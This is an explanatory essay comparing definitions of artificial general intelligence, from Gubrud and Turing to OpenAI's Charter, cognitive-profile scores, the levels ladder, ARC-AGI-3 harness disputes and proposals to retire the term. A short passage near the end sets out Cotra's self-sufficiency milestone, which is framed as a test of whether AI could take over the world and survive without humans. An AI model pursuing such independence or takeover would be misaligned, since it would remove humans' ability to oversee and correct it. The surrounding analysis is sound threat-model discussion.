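# Defining AGI as equivalence to a close collaborator over a year-long project

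## What are the main ways of defining AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with broad, roughly human-level ability. Unlike a chess program, which can beat every living player but do nothing else, an AGI could do most of the mental work that people do. Several large AI companies have made building it their stated goal, and the term now appears in government strategies and commercial contracts. The threshold for AGI is still disputed, and Fletcher and Khan (2026) report in *Pathways to AGI* that no agreed definition exists. They attribute this partly to the companies, which tend to define AGI around the strengths of their own models.

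Under the proposed close-collaborator definition, a system is AGI if working with it on a project for about a year is functionally equivalent to working with a close human collaborator. Most older definitions don't specify how long the work should last, and they disagree about whom to compare the system with and on what work.

### Operational and functional definitions

An operational definition specifies which observations would settle whether a term applies. For "a hot day", it would give the thermometer's location and the reading required. For AGI, it would give a set of tests, or at least a kind of evidence, that an enthusiast and a sceptic could both accept before seeing the results.

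A functional definition identifies a thing by the job it does, regardless of how it works inside. Pendulum clocks and quartz clocks have different mechanisms, but both count as clocks because they keep time. The opposite approach would define AGI by its inner workings, such as whether it processes information as a brain does or is conscious. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described one such view, "strong AI", which holds that a computer with the right program is a mind and literally understands. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), rejects strong AI as a basis for defining AGI because scientists have no agreed method for finding out whether a machine is conscious. A machine's abilities are much easier to measure, and they matter more for judging its effects.

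A definition can be functional without being operational. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This leaves the mechanism open, as a functional definition should, but doesn't indicate what observation would confirm that a system qualifies. A future definition could also be operational without being functional. Morris and colleagues note that research into the internal mechanisms of neural networks may eventually yield measures of how a system works, which future definitions could use.

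### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud worried that fully automated military production would destabilise any standoff between equal powers. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human thinking. Morris and colleagues read this as partly a definition by inner workings, because it compares the systems with the brain. But Gubrud also gives a functional criterion. He says the systems need not copy the brain or be "conscious", and that what matters is whether they can replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or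 planning a battle.

The term spread from a different source, a book edited by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that its provisional title in about 2002 was "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), including Legg, date this to 2001 in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* and add that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. The editors rejected "strong AI" partly because Searle had already given it another meaning. They also thought it rude to call existing systems "weak" when IBM's Deep Blue, for example, played chess well. In *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) offered the phrase as a name for a previously unnamed body of research. Their description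 of an AGI included some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the new name came from some researchers who thought their colleagues had become too absorbed in single tasks such as games, and who wanted to return to the original aim of building broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the label as a slight on everyone else.

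Definitions of AGI also dropped physical tasks. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. A later proposal, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, was that an AGI should be able to walk into a stranger's home and make coffee. Robots continued to struggle to open doors and do laundry. According to Mitchell, the common definitions then narrowed to cognitive tasks, and later to tasks a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

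By the time companies adopted the term AGI, it had already come to mean mostly desk work, though their definitions differ. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI by the ability to do most economically valuable work. Fletcher and Khan quote Google DeepMind's definition, AI at least as capable as humans "at most cognitive tasks", and a Microsoft text that defines AGI as the point where AI matches human performance at all tasks. OpenAI has since become less specific. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeats the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but does not define AGI.

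### Imitation and economic value

Alan Turing's imitation game, from 1950, is the best-known attempt to test a related question, whether machines can think. A judge exchanges text messages with a human or a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell it from an ordinary person. Morris and colleagues doubt that this is a good criterion for AGI, because in practice it often shows how easily people are fooled, and modern language models already pass some versions of it.

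Later proposals make an employer the judge. Nils Nilsson, another AI pioneer, suggested an "employment test", quoted in the essay *agi (disambiguation)*, which measures progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can perform acceptably. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has a version closer to Turing's, in which an AI agent does a job without revealing what it is and passes if the employer decides to hire it. Fletcher and Khan report that Mann would consider "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI, to have arrived once agents pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

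OpenAI's Charter gives the standard economic definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition compares AI systems with people doing paid work, and the evidence would be results across the occupations that make up most of the economy. Its advantages are that it is functional and that the economy supplies a ready-made list of tasks that people value enough to pay for.

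It also leaves terms undefined. Fletcher and Khan point out that "humans" could mean the best person for the job, an average one or one picked at random. "Most" could refer to tasks, jobs, hours or wages, and these would give different dates for the arrival of AGI. Morris and colleagues argue that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined price. They also object that a test based on economic value seems to require the system to be deployed, although law or custom may keep a capable machine out of a job for years. They would count what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

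It is also unclear whether the Charter's definition covers physical labour. Nursing and building are economically valuable, so the wording seems to include them. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did not intend this, since it shut its robotics division in 2021. The definition also sets no limit on cost, so a system that outperformed an accountant but cost ten times the accountant's salary would still satisfy it.

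### A profile of abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures this using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides general intelligence into broad abilities and each of those into narrower ones. Psychologists developed the theory from human test results using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which results rise and fall together. The paper scores systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

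They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability (10% each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems without a learned recipe | 0% | 7% |
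| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invented facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
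| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each row's score is a sum of smaller scores. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, is worth ten points: four for induction, two each for deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe), and one each for planning and adaptation. GPT-5 scored seven. It got full points for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half the points for induction, and none for adaptation, which examiners can test with a card-sorting game where the player has to infer a hidden rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

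The tests are task descriptions with examples rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand using the best material available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to raise a score by training on the test questions. Two graders may also disagree, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

The most striking result is that both models scored zero on long-term memory storage. The sample questions test things a colleague would find trivial, such as recalling the name of someone met yesterday or formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Users work around this gap by loading documents and past exchanges into the model's context window, the text it can take in at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one is inefficient and fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated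 context. If they are right about those tasks, the gap would also be a serious problem in a year-long project.

A single total can hide a gap of this kind. The paper itself warns that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a sort of amnesia, and it recommends publishing the score for each ability alongside the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging itself, because an average lets strength in one ability make up for failure in another. It proposes recalculating the score under a range of assumptions about how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses, then taking the area under the resulting curve. If a system were scored only on its weakest ability, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to zero.

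The equal weights are also a choice. They make reaction time and related abilities count as much as all of mathematics, and Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weightings could be reasonable. They state that the score excludes movement and touch and does not predict how much work a system could automate. They don't define AGI by how much money it makes, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. The same objection applies to the $100 billion profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered. They use a separate name, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

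The figures only go up to 2025. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the framework still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* covers some later models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but it uses a different set of 17 benchmarks, so its results can't be added to the series.

Google DeepMind has since proposed its own profile. Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with real people. Their ten faculties overlap with the earlier list but add attention, metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking) and social cognition. They would report speed separately because it depends partly on hardware. They would give the system and a large representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education the same tasks under the same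 conditions, then state what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty. They set no passing mark, and they think even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

### Levels of performance

In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed a series of levels instead of a single threshold, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. They rate systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is how wide a range of tasks it does that well. The examples below are theirs, from September 2023.

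| Level | Performance threshold | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where humans do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
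| 4: Exceptional (once "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

A general system reaches a level when it meets that level's threshold on most cognitive tasks, which include learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help. Being able to do physical tasks makes a system more general but is not required. The chatbots of 2023 were "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but "Emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they were at level 1 overall.

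The ladder shows how far apart the other definitions are. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" is the best match for many of them, Legg's included, while OpenAI's Charter fits "Exceptional AGI" better. Two people could agree entirely about what a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because one has the median skilled worker in mind and the other has the top 1%. (Whether any system has already qualified is a separate quarrel.)

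The comparison group matters at least as much as the percentile. Burnell and colleagues would test against a broad sample of adults, whereas Morris and colleagues count only people who have the skill in question. For example, the median adult can hardly draft a commercial lease, while the median property lawyer does it every week, so a system might score well above the 50th percentile of adults but far below the 50th percentile of property lawyers. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, gives a reason to prefer the stricter group: employers fill most jobs with specialists, not people picked at random.

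The ladder is incomplete as an operational definition. Scientific American notes that the 2023 paper does not specify which tasks to use, how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one, or how to establish the human benchmarks. Morris told the magazine that choosing the tasks remained an open research question. Her paper does recommend tasks that people value in real life over tasks that are easy to score automatically. Without an agreed list, placing a system on the ladder is a matter of judgement. According to Todd, the paper's 2025 update still had AI at "Emerging".

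### Learning efficiency and length of work

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks that all such lists of tasks measure the wrong thing. In a 2019 paper he defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", adjusted for the knowledge a system starts with, the practice it gets and how unfamiliar the new tasks are. He argues that a developer with enough examples of a task can get a system to score highly on it, and that this score reveals little about how the system would handle a task nobody prepared it for. Suppose two programs play a game equally well, one after ten rounds of practice and the other after ten million. A skills test would give them the same score, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent.

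It is therefore natural to compare the system with another learner who is new to the problem, and to test it on tasks that neither it nor its makers have seen. Chollet built the ARC-AGI benchmarks this way, using visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for computers. In the latest version, the system plays unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the demands of these games as novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. ARC Prize records each run with the model's written reasoning, so an analyst can see whether the system won and where it went wrong.

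Other theorists also emphasise adaptation. Fletcher and Khan cite Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, and Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define it by how well an agent can reach its goals across many different settings. Legg and Hutter's definition is elegant, but it includes no human to compare the machine with. A more practical doubt about Chollet's approach is that a system might learn strange puzzles quickly and still be a poor colleague. *agi (disambiguation)* argues that most jobs are more than bundles of tasks and also require initiative and dealing with other people.

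None of the definitions so far depends on how long a task takes. An early exception is a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which an AI is given $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. Morris and colleagues think the single-minded pursuit of profit could encourage dangerous behaviour, but they approve of testing an AI on a long, many-step task in the real world.

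Length-of-work definitions set the threshold for AGI partly by how long the work takes. Richard Ngo's "t-AGI" treats the duration as a variable, so a system qualifies for a given *t* if it beats most human experts who have time *t* for the task. The close-collaborator definition fixes the duration at about a year and compares the system with one close human collaborator on the same kind of project. The evidence would be how the project goes, including how well the system retains what it learns along the way. The other families of definitions use a judge's impression, an economy or a sample of test-takers as the comparison.

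| Family | Compared with | Range of tasks | Physical work? | Cost specified? | Duration specified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (Turing) | A human conversation partner | Conversation by text | No | No | No |
| Economic (OpenAI's Charter) | Humans in paid work; which ones is unclear | Most economically valuable work | The wording suggests yes; the intention is doubtful | No | No |
| Cognitive profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | No | No | No, though speed is one of the ten |
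| Performance levels (Morris and colleagues) | Adults with the relevant skill, by percentile | Most cognitive tasks, including learning new ones | Not required | No | No |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | Another learner new to the task | Unfamiliar tasks within a stated scope | Not required | Not in money; prior knowledge and practice count | No |
| Length of work (close-collaborator definition) | A close human collaborator | Whatever the project involves | Not stated | No | Yes, about a year |

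## What goes wrong when AGI is left vague?

Suppose two managers test the same AI system on 100 bookkeeping tasks. The system completes 80 correctly on its own and another 15 after someone points out a mistake, and it fails the remaining five. Both managers accept these results, but one concludes that the system can do a bookkeeper's job, since human bookkeepers need corrections too. The other would never hire a bookkeeper who got one in five tasks wrong on the first attempt. More testing won't settle the question, because the managers disagree about what the job requires.

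Disputes about AGI are often about what the term means. In 2023 a team at Microsoft claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that both sides of the debate that followed largely agreed on what the model had done and argued over whether it counted as general intelligence. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, points to claims from April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had already arrived, while other serious people still thought it was a decade or more away. One person may use the term to mean a 2025 chatbot with access to tools, and another to mean an AI that could run a civilisation without humans.

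### The settings a loose definition leaves open

Aguilera Briones finds at least three unstated choices in the standard "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The computer scientist Julian Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, also asks how much training or prompting the system may have, how fast and cheap it must be, and how good the result has to be. With the length of the work added, a loose definition leaves roughly seven choices open.

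| Setting | A lenient choice | A strict choice |
|---|---|---|
| Which humans | An adult picked at random | A specialist in the task |
| Which tasks | Questions with written answers | All work, including physical work |
| What share of the tasks | Just over half | 99% |
| Reliability on each task | Succeeds half the time | Succeeds 99 times in 100 |
| Cost | Any price | No more than a person would charge |
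| Help | Custom software, worked examples and human corrections | One plain instruction |
| Duration | Minutes | A year |

Even with only two options per setting, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible definitions, and a system could meet some of them years before others.

It is easy to confuse the share of tasks a system can do with how reliably it does them. A system that always succeeds at 80% of an office's tasks and always fails at the rest has the same average score as one that succeeds at every task 80% of the time, so a definition that only requires a high average would not distinguish between them. But the office could hand the first system four-fifths of its work and stop checking it, whereas someone would have to check everything the second one did.

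The help humans get also complicates the comparison. People train for years before they are good at a job, so it might be unfair to ban special preparation for the machine. A reader of Todd's essay points out that a mathematician with software is far more capable than one with pencil and paper. A fair definition would therefore have to state which tools and how much time the human gets.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

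The most careful case that AGI is already here comes from Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics at the University of California San Diego. In an invited comment in *Nature* in 2026, which Erika Johnson summarises for the university, they argue that current language models qualify by reasonable standards. They sort the evidence into three tiers: basic literacy and adequate conversation; expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans ever achieve. They judge that the best models have reached the first two and think it unreasonable to demand the third, since we call ordinary people intelligent without it.

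They answer several objections by asking whether humans would meet the same standard. Models state falsehoods with confidence, but people have false memories and biases. Others object that models have no bodies, and they point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't diminish his intelligence. No individual can do every cognitive task, so a machine shouldn't have to either. They also don't require profitability or perfect reliability, which they see as demands that industry makes of a product.

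This position is consistent, but it depends on comparing the model with one person. It works less well as a guide to what a model could do in that person's job. The three tiers, as Johnson describes them, don't include working on something for months or getting better at it with experience. An average office worker does both, though they would fail the olympiad.

Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, defines AGI more loosely, as "the ability to figure things out". It claims that AI agents that can work for long stretches already meet this definition. In its main example, a company founder asks an agent to find someone for a hybrid marketing and engineering job. The agent searches job titles, switches to conference talks, checks who has a following on social media, and after 31 minutes produces one candidate and a draft email. Sequoia gives no success rate for such searches. It admits that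 the definition is imprecise and comes from investors. Investors have a stake in whether agents count as AGI, and Sequoia uses the same essay to advise founders on how to package and price agents' work.

Others reached the same conclusion by using these systems. *AGI is Here*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, sets four criteria for AGI that its author would have accepted in 2018: a system should be able to reason in new ways, plan, achieve goals, and meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can. He thought two models released that month, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, met the first three. The fourth seemed debatable to him because neither could make a peanut butter sandwich, but he attributed this more to the surrounding software and hardware than to the models. He called the result "minimum viable AGI".

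Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 basically met OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Ajeya Cotra replied in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. She pointed to useful things people do that the model could not, such as running a profitable vending machine, and didn't think better prompts or software would close the whole gap. She thought agents still lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory, which would explain why they could beat experts at one-off tasks but still do badly on long, open-ended projects.

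Todd makes a similar reply about the models of early 2026. He lists things they did worse than almost all humans, including managing any task that took more than a couple of days, such as hiring a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Some people say the models already have the raw intelligence and only need the right software around them. Todd answers that some of the gaps look like gaps in raw skill. And if the models do need that software, AGI won't exist until someone builds it.

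Lists of failures go out of date quickly. Todd's also included simple web navigation, but by September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported that the company's new model completed 72.6% of the tasks in a demanding test of computer use. But the two sides' examples also differ in duration, which newer models don't change. Sequoia's agent worked for half an hour, while Todd's contractor and Cotra's vending machine need attention for days or months. Part of the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived is therefore about how long a task the system must handle.

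### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would look back on about this time, and perhaps this model, as the moment when AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI made no such formal claim in its launch materials, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's remark as a historical claim, like dating the smartphone era from a phone that lacked most later features. Such a claim is hard to test because it depends on what people will think in a few years. Bauschard's own verdict is "proto-AGI".

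The argument over evidence centred on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses, the software that passes a model information, carries out its chosen actions and controls what it can remember. With the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next, it scored 99.9%.

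The second run also cost less, at $18,817. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. On this benchmark, then, the memory available to the model affected its score more than its reasoning effort did.

The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, so it is the better basis for ranking them. The adapter is arguably closer to the conditions under which people play, because a human player remembers what she was thinking a moment ago. Many reports mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did this. When both models use the Standard harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which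 is still very large.

The same argument had already come up in July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI reran Sol with settings that kept its reasoning between moves and summarised older material, and reported a score of 38.3%. Chollet, who created the benchmark, responded that harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format are off limits, but that general-purpose settings available to every developer who uses the model are acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

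Even with the higher score, ARC Prize didn't call Astra AGI. It praised the model, which used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but said that mastering the benchmark is not proof of AGI because the puzzles are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called the system impressive and made the same point. He expected it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks and thought the main unknown was how robust its new abilities were.

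### Four definitions applied to one model

Astra is a good test case because its results are public and both sides mostly accept them. The table applies four standards to it. The last is a milestone that Cotra proposes as a replacement for AGI. She notes that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has used something similar as a working definition.

| Standard | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
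|---|---|---|
| Flexible competence like an individual human's (Chen and colleagues) | They judged that earlier, weaker models had already reached their first two tiers | Yes |
| Efficient learning of unfamiliar tasks (Chollet) | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, with fewer moves than people on most levels | Strong, but only shown in closed games |
| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | 72.6% on computer use, 59.3% on office tasks, 41.4% on automating workflows | Not shown |
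| AI that could sustain itself if all humans died (Cotra) | People still build and run the power plants, mines and chip factories | No |

One might expect OpenAI to care most about the Charter row. The percentages collected by Business Standard give the share of test tasks that Astra completed. They don't compare Astra with workers on the same tasks, and three benchmarks are a small sample of the economy. OpenAI has a test designed around paid professional work, GDPval, but EconoTimes (2026) reported in late October that the company had given no GDPval result for Astra. So most of the evidence in the launch dispute was about learning new games, although OpenAI's definition of AGI is about work.

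Aguilera Briones ran a similar exercise on evidence from 2024 and 2025. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definitions. A performance-based definition supported the claim, but definitions based on levels, psychology and learning efficiency did not. The claim remained undecided under the economic definition, for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. He did all the scoring himself, and nobody has repeated it independently.

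The verdict under the learning-efficiency definition has changed the most since then. The best entry in the 2025 ARC competition solved 24% of the private puzzles from an earlier version of the benchmark. New evidence changes people's minds once they have agreed which definition they are testing.

### Why usage stays loose

Toner argues that the differences between definitions of AGI matter because AI abilities are "jagged", far above human level at some things and far below it at others. A system can therefore satisfy one definition years before another. For a long time this seemed unlikely, because people expected AI to improve evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, and to meet every definition at about the same time. Toner describes AGI as a fuzzy cloud of related ideas. The term was useful when AI was still far from the cloud. In the early 2000s, "general"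 distinguished the goal from programs that could only read postcodes or filter spam. Today's systems are inside the cloud, so the term is no longer very informative.

The targets for AGI also change over time. Togelius shows that even the economic target changes without anyone revising the definition, because the economy changes as machines take over tasks. Copying manuscripts, checking spelling and setting type were all once human jobs. If AGI means a machine that does most of the valuable work of its day, he argues, then civilisation has reached AGI several times already. People also make the test harder after a machine passes it. This can be unfair, but it can also be reasonable when the test turns out to be easier than it looked, as when a program without general intelligence won at chess, which had seemed to require it.

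Aguilera Briones also points out that whoever sets the definition determines when someone can announce AGI's arrival, which may move share prices or bring regulation into force. He notes that OpenAI's chief executive has questioned whether the term is useful while the company continues to raise money on the promise of building AGI. A definition chosen by a company that profits from it deserves the same suspicion as a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, though the definition may still be good.

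People with opposite aims can both claim that AGI is here. *AGI is Here* makes the claim in the hope of waking people up to the danger. Todd thinks it has the reverse effect, because if this is AGI and life goes on as usual, people will conclude that AGI was never a big deal. One commenter on the post worried about crying wolf for the same reason, and preferred to describe what AI could do three years ago, last year and last month.

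Some of this vagueness may be permanent. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", words from politics, art and morality that both describe and evaluate, so competent speakers never stop arguing about them. "Intelligence" has some of these features, since calling something intelligent is partly a compliment. Aguilera Briones infers that more evidence about what AI can do will not end the argument by itself, though he doesn't claim that AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions.

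### A formal argument that AGI is relative

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, goes further and argues that the bare statement "this system is AGI" is undefined. He writes the full claim as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the system, T is a family of tasks, μ is a distribution that weights the tasks, Π is a measure of performance, and B is a budget of computing power, memory, data, time and tools. A system must satisfy nine conditions. The breadth condition requires it to score at least θ with probability at least 1 − δ on a task drawn at random according to μ. Someone must also choose the threshold θ and the tolerated failure rate δ. The other conditions cover adapting to a task, benefiting from earlier tasks, combining skills, robustness, autonomy, using tools, judging its own chances of success, and respecting constraints.

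Majumdar's first theorem is that the verdict can change when μ changes. The proof takes a system that does well on one task and badly on another. The system passes if all the weight is on the first task and fails if all the weight is on the second. This is correct, and it also applies to other tests, such as a driving test. It shows that a claim about AGI needs a stated mix of tasks, but not that every change in the mix changes the verdict. A system that scored above θ on every task in T would satisfy the breadth condition under any weighting. His fourth theorem shows that a system's lowest average score, across all possible weightings, equals its score on its worst task. So a standard that doesn't depend on μ does exist, but it is extremely demanding.

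In another theorem, Majumdar concludes that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can destroy a system's status as AGI, but his proof needs a change larger than δ. Suppose the definition tolerates failure on 10% of tasks and the system fails on 2%. Adding tasks it fails would push it over the limit only if they took up more than 8% of the total weight. The status is therefore fragile only for a system that is already close to the limit. A companion theorem says that no system can be robust against every kind of disturbance, but its proof works only if the definition tolerates no failures.

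Majumdar's boldest result is that no computer program, including the AGI itself, can certify AGI. It rests on Rice's theorem. Rice proved in 1953 that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. But the theorem is about programs that may run for ever, and Majumdar's systems have limits on time and memory. If the list of tasks is finite and every run has to end by a deadline, an examiner can run the system on all of them. Even where Rice's theorem applies, it only rules out a procedure that is right about every program. An examiner can still test one particular system on a random sample of tasks and estimate how often it succeeds, which is all that a practical definition requires.

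Majumdar also calls AGI timelines "category errors". That objection applies to forecasts that don't specify the tasks and the budget, and forecasters can answer it by specifying both.

### Dropping, replacing or fixing the term

Toner would drop the term "AGI". She finds that people mostly use it for one of two purposes. Some want to predict a sharp change, and she advises them to name the milestone that would cause it, such as fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as humans, or AI that deserves moral consideration. Others only want to say that AI has a long way to go. She thinks they can say "far more capable than what we have today", or "superintelligence" if they need a single word. She concedes that "superintelligence" is also vague and just refers to something further off. Like "AGI", it will presumably become less useful as systems approach it.

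Togelius agrees that writers should stop using the word, and suggests replacing it with something more precise each time it appears in an argument. He warns that this is hard work and often narrows the argument. That narrowing seems a good reason to do it, because specific claims are easier to challenge. It is difficult to disagree with "AGI will transform medicine", but if the claim is about a system that reads scans, or one that runs clinical trials, a doctor can explain what would go wrong.

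Cotra's replacement is a "self-sufficient AI population". She means a set of AI systems, together with the chips, robots, factories and power supplies they depend on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to repair the machinery, mine quartz, etch chips and eventually invent new technology as resources ran short. In January 2026 she thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

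Cotra chose self-sufficiency as her milestone because she wants to know whether AI could take over the world, and AIs that wiped out humanity before they were self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. The milestone also reveals a disagreement that the word "AGI" had hidden, since many people who are happy to say that we already have AGI would find her ten-year estimate absurd. However, nobody can run the test, and Cotra expects a period when humans still do a few jobs and it is unclear how much the AIs need them. The milestone also depends on both AI's abilities and how widely companies have deployed it. She accepts this because she expects the industry to automate itself as soon as it can. Self-sufficiency comes far too late to be useful for questions about employment, because AI could replace most office workers long before it could mine its own quartz.

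Todd prefers a series of milestones, including AI that automates coding, AI research, most remote work and finally its own supply of chips and energy. He admits that such lists are less catchy than "AGI". The term "transformative AI" is already available as a single broad substitute. Holden Karnofsky defined it as AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition captures what people care about, but it doesn't help them tell in advance which systems would have that effect.

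In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a threshold. They and others see AI as a "normal technology" that will have major effects, but not the extreme ones some people predict. If they are right, splitting AGI into several smaller milestones would not help much, because no single achievement would mark the change.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argue that the field should pursue a goal other than AGI. They claim that human intelligence isn't general to begin with. In their view, Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other humans are so bad at it, and a computer program can easily beat him. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this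 confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

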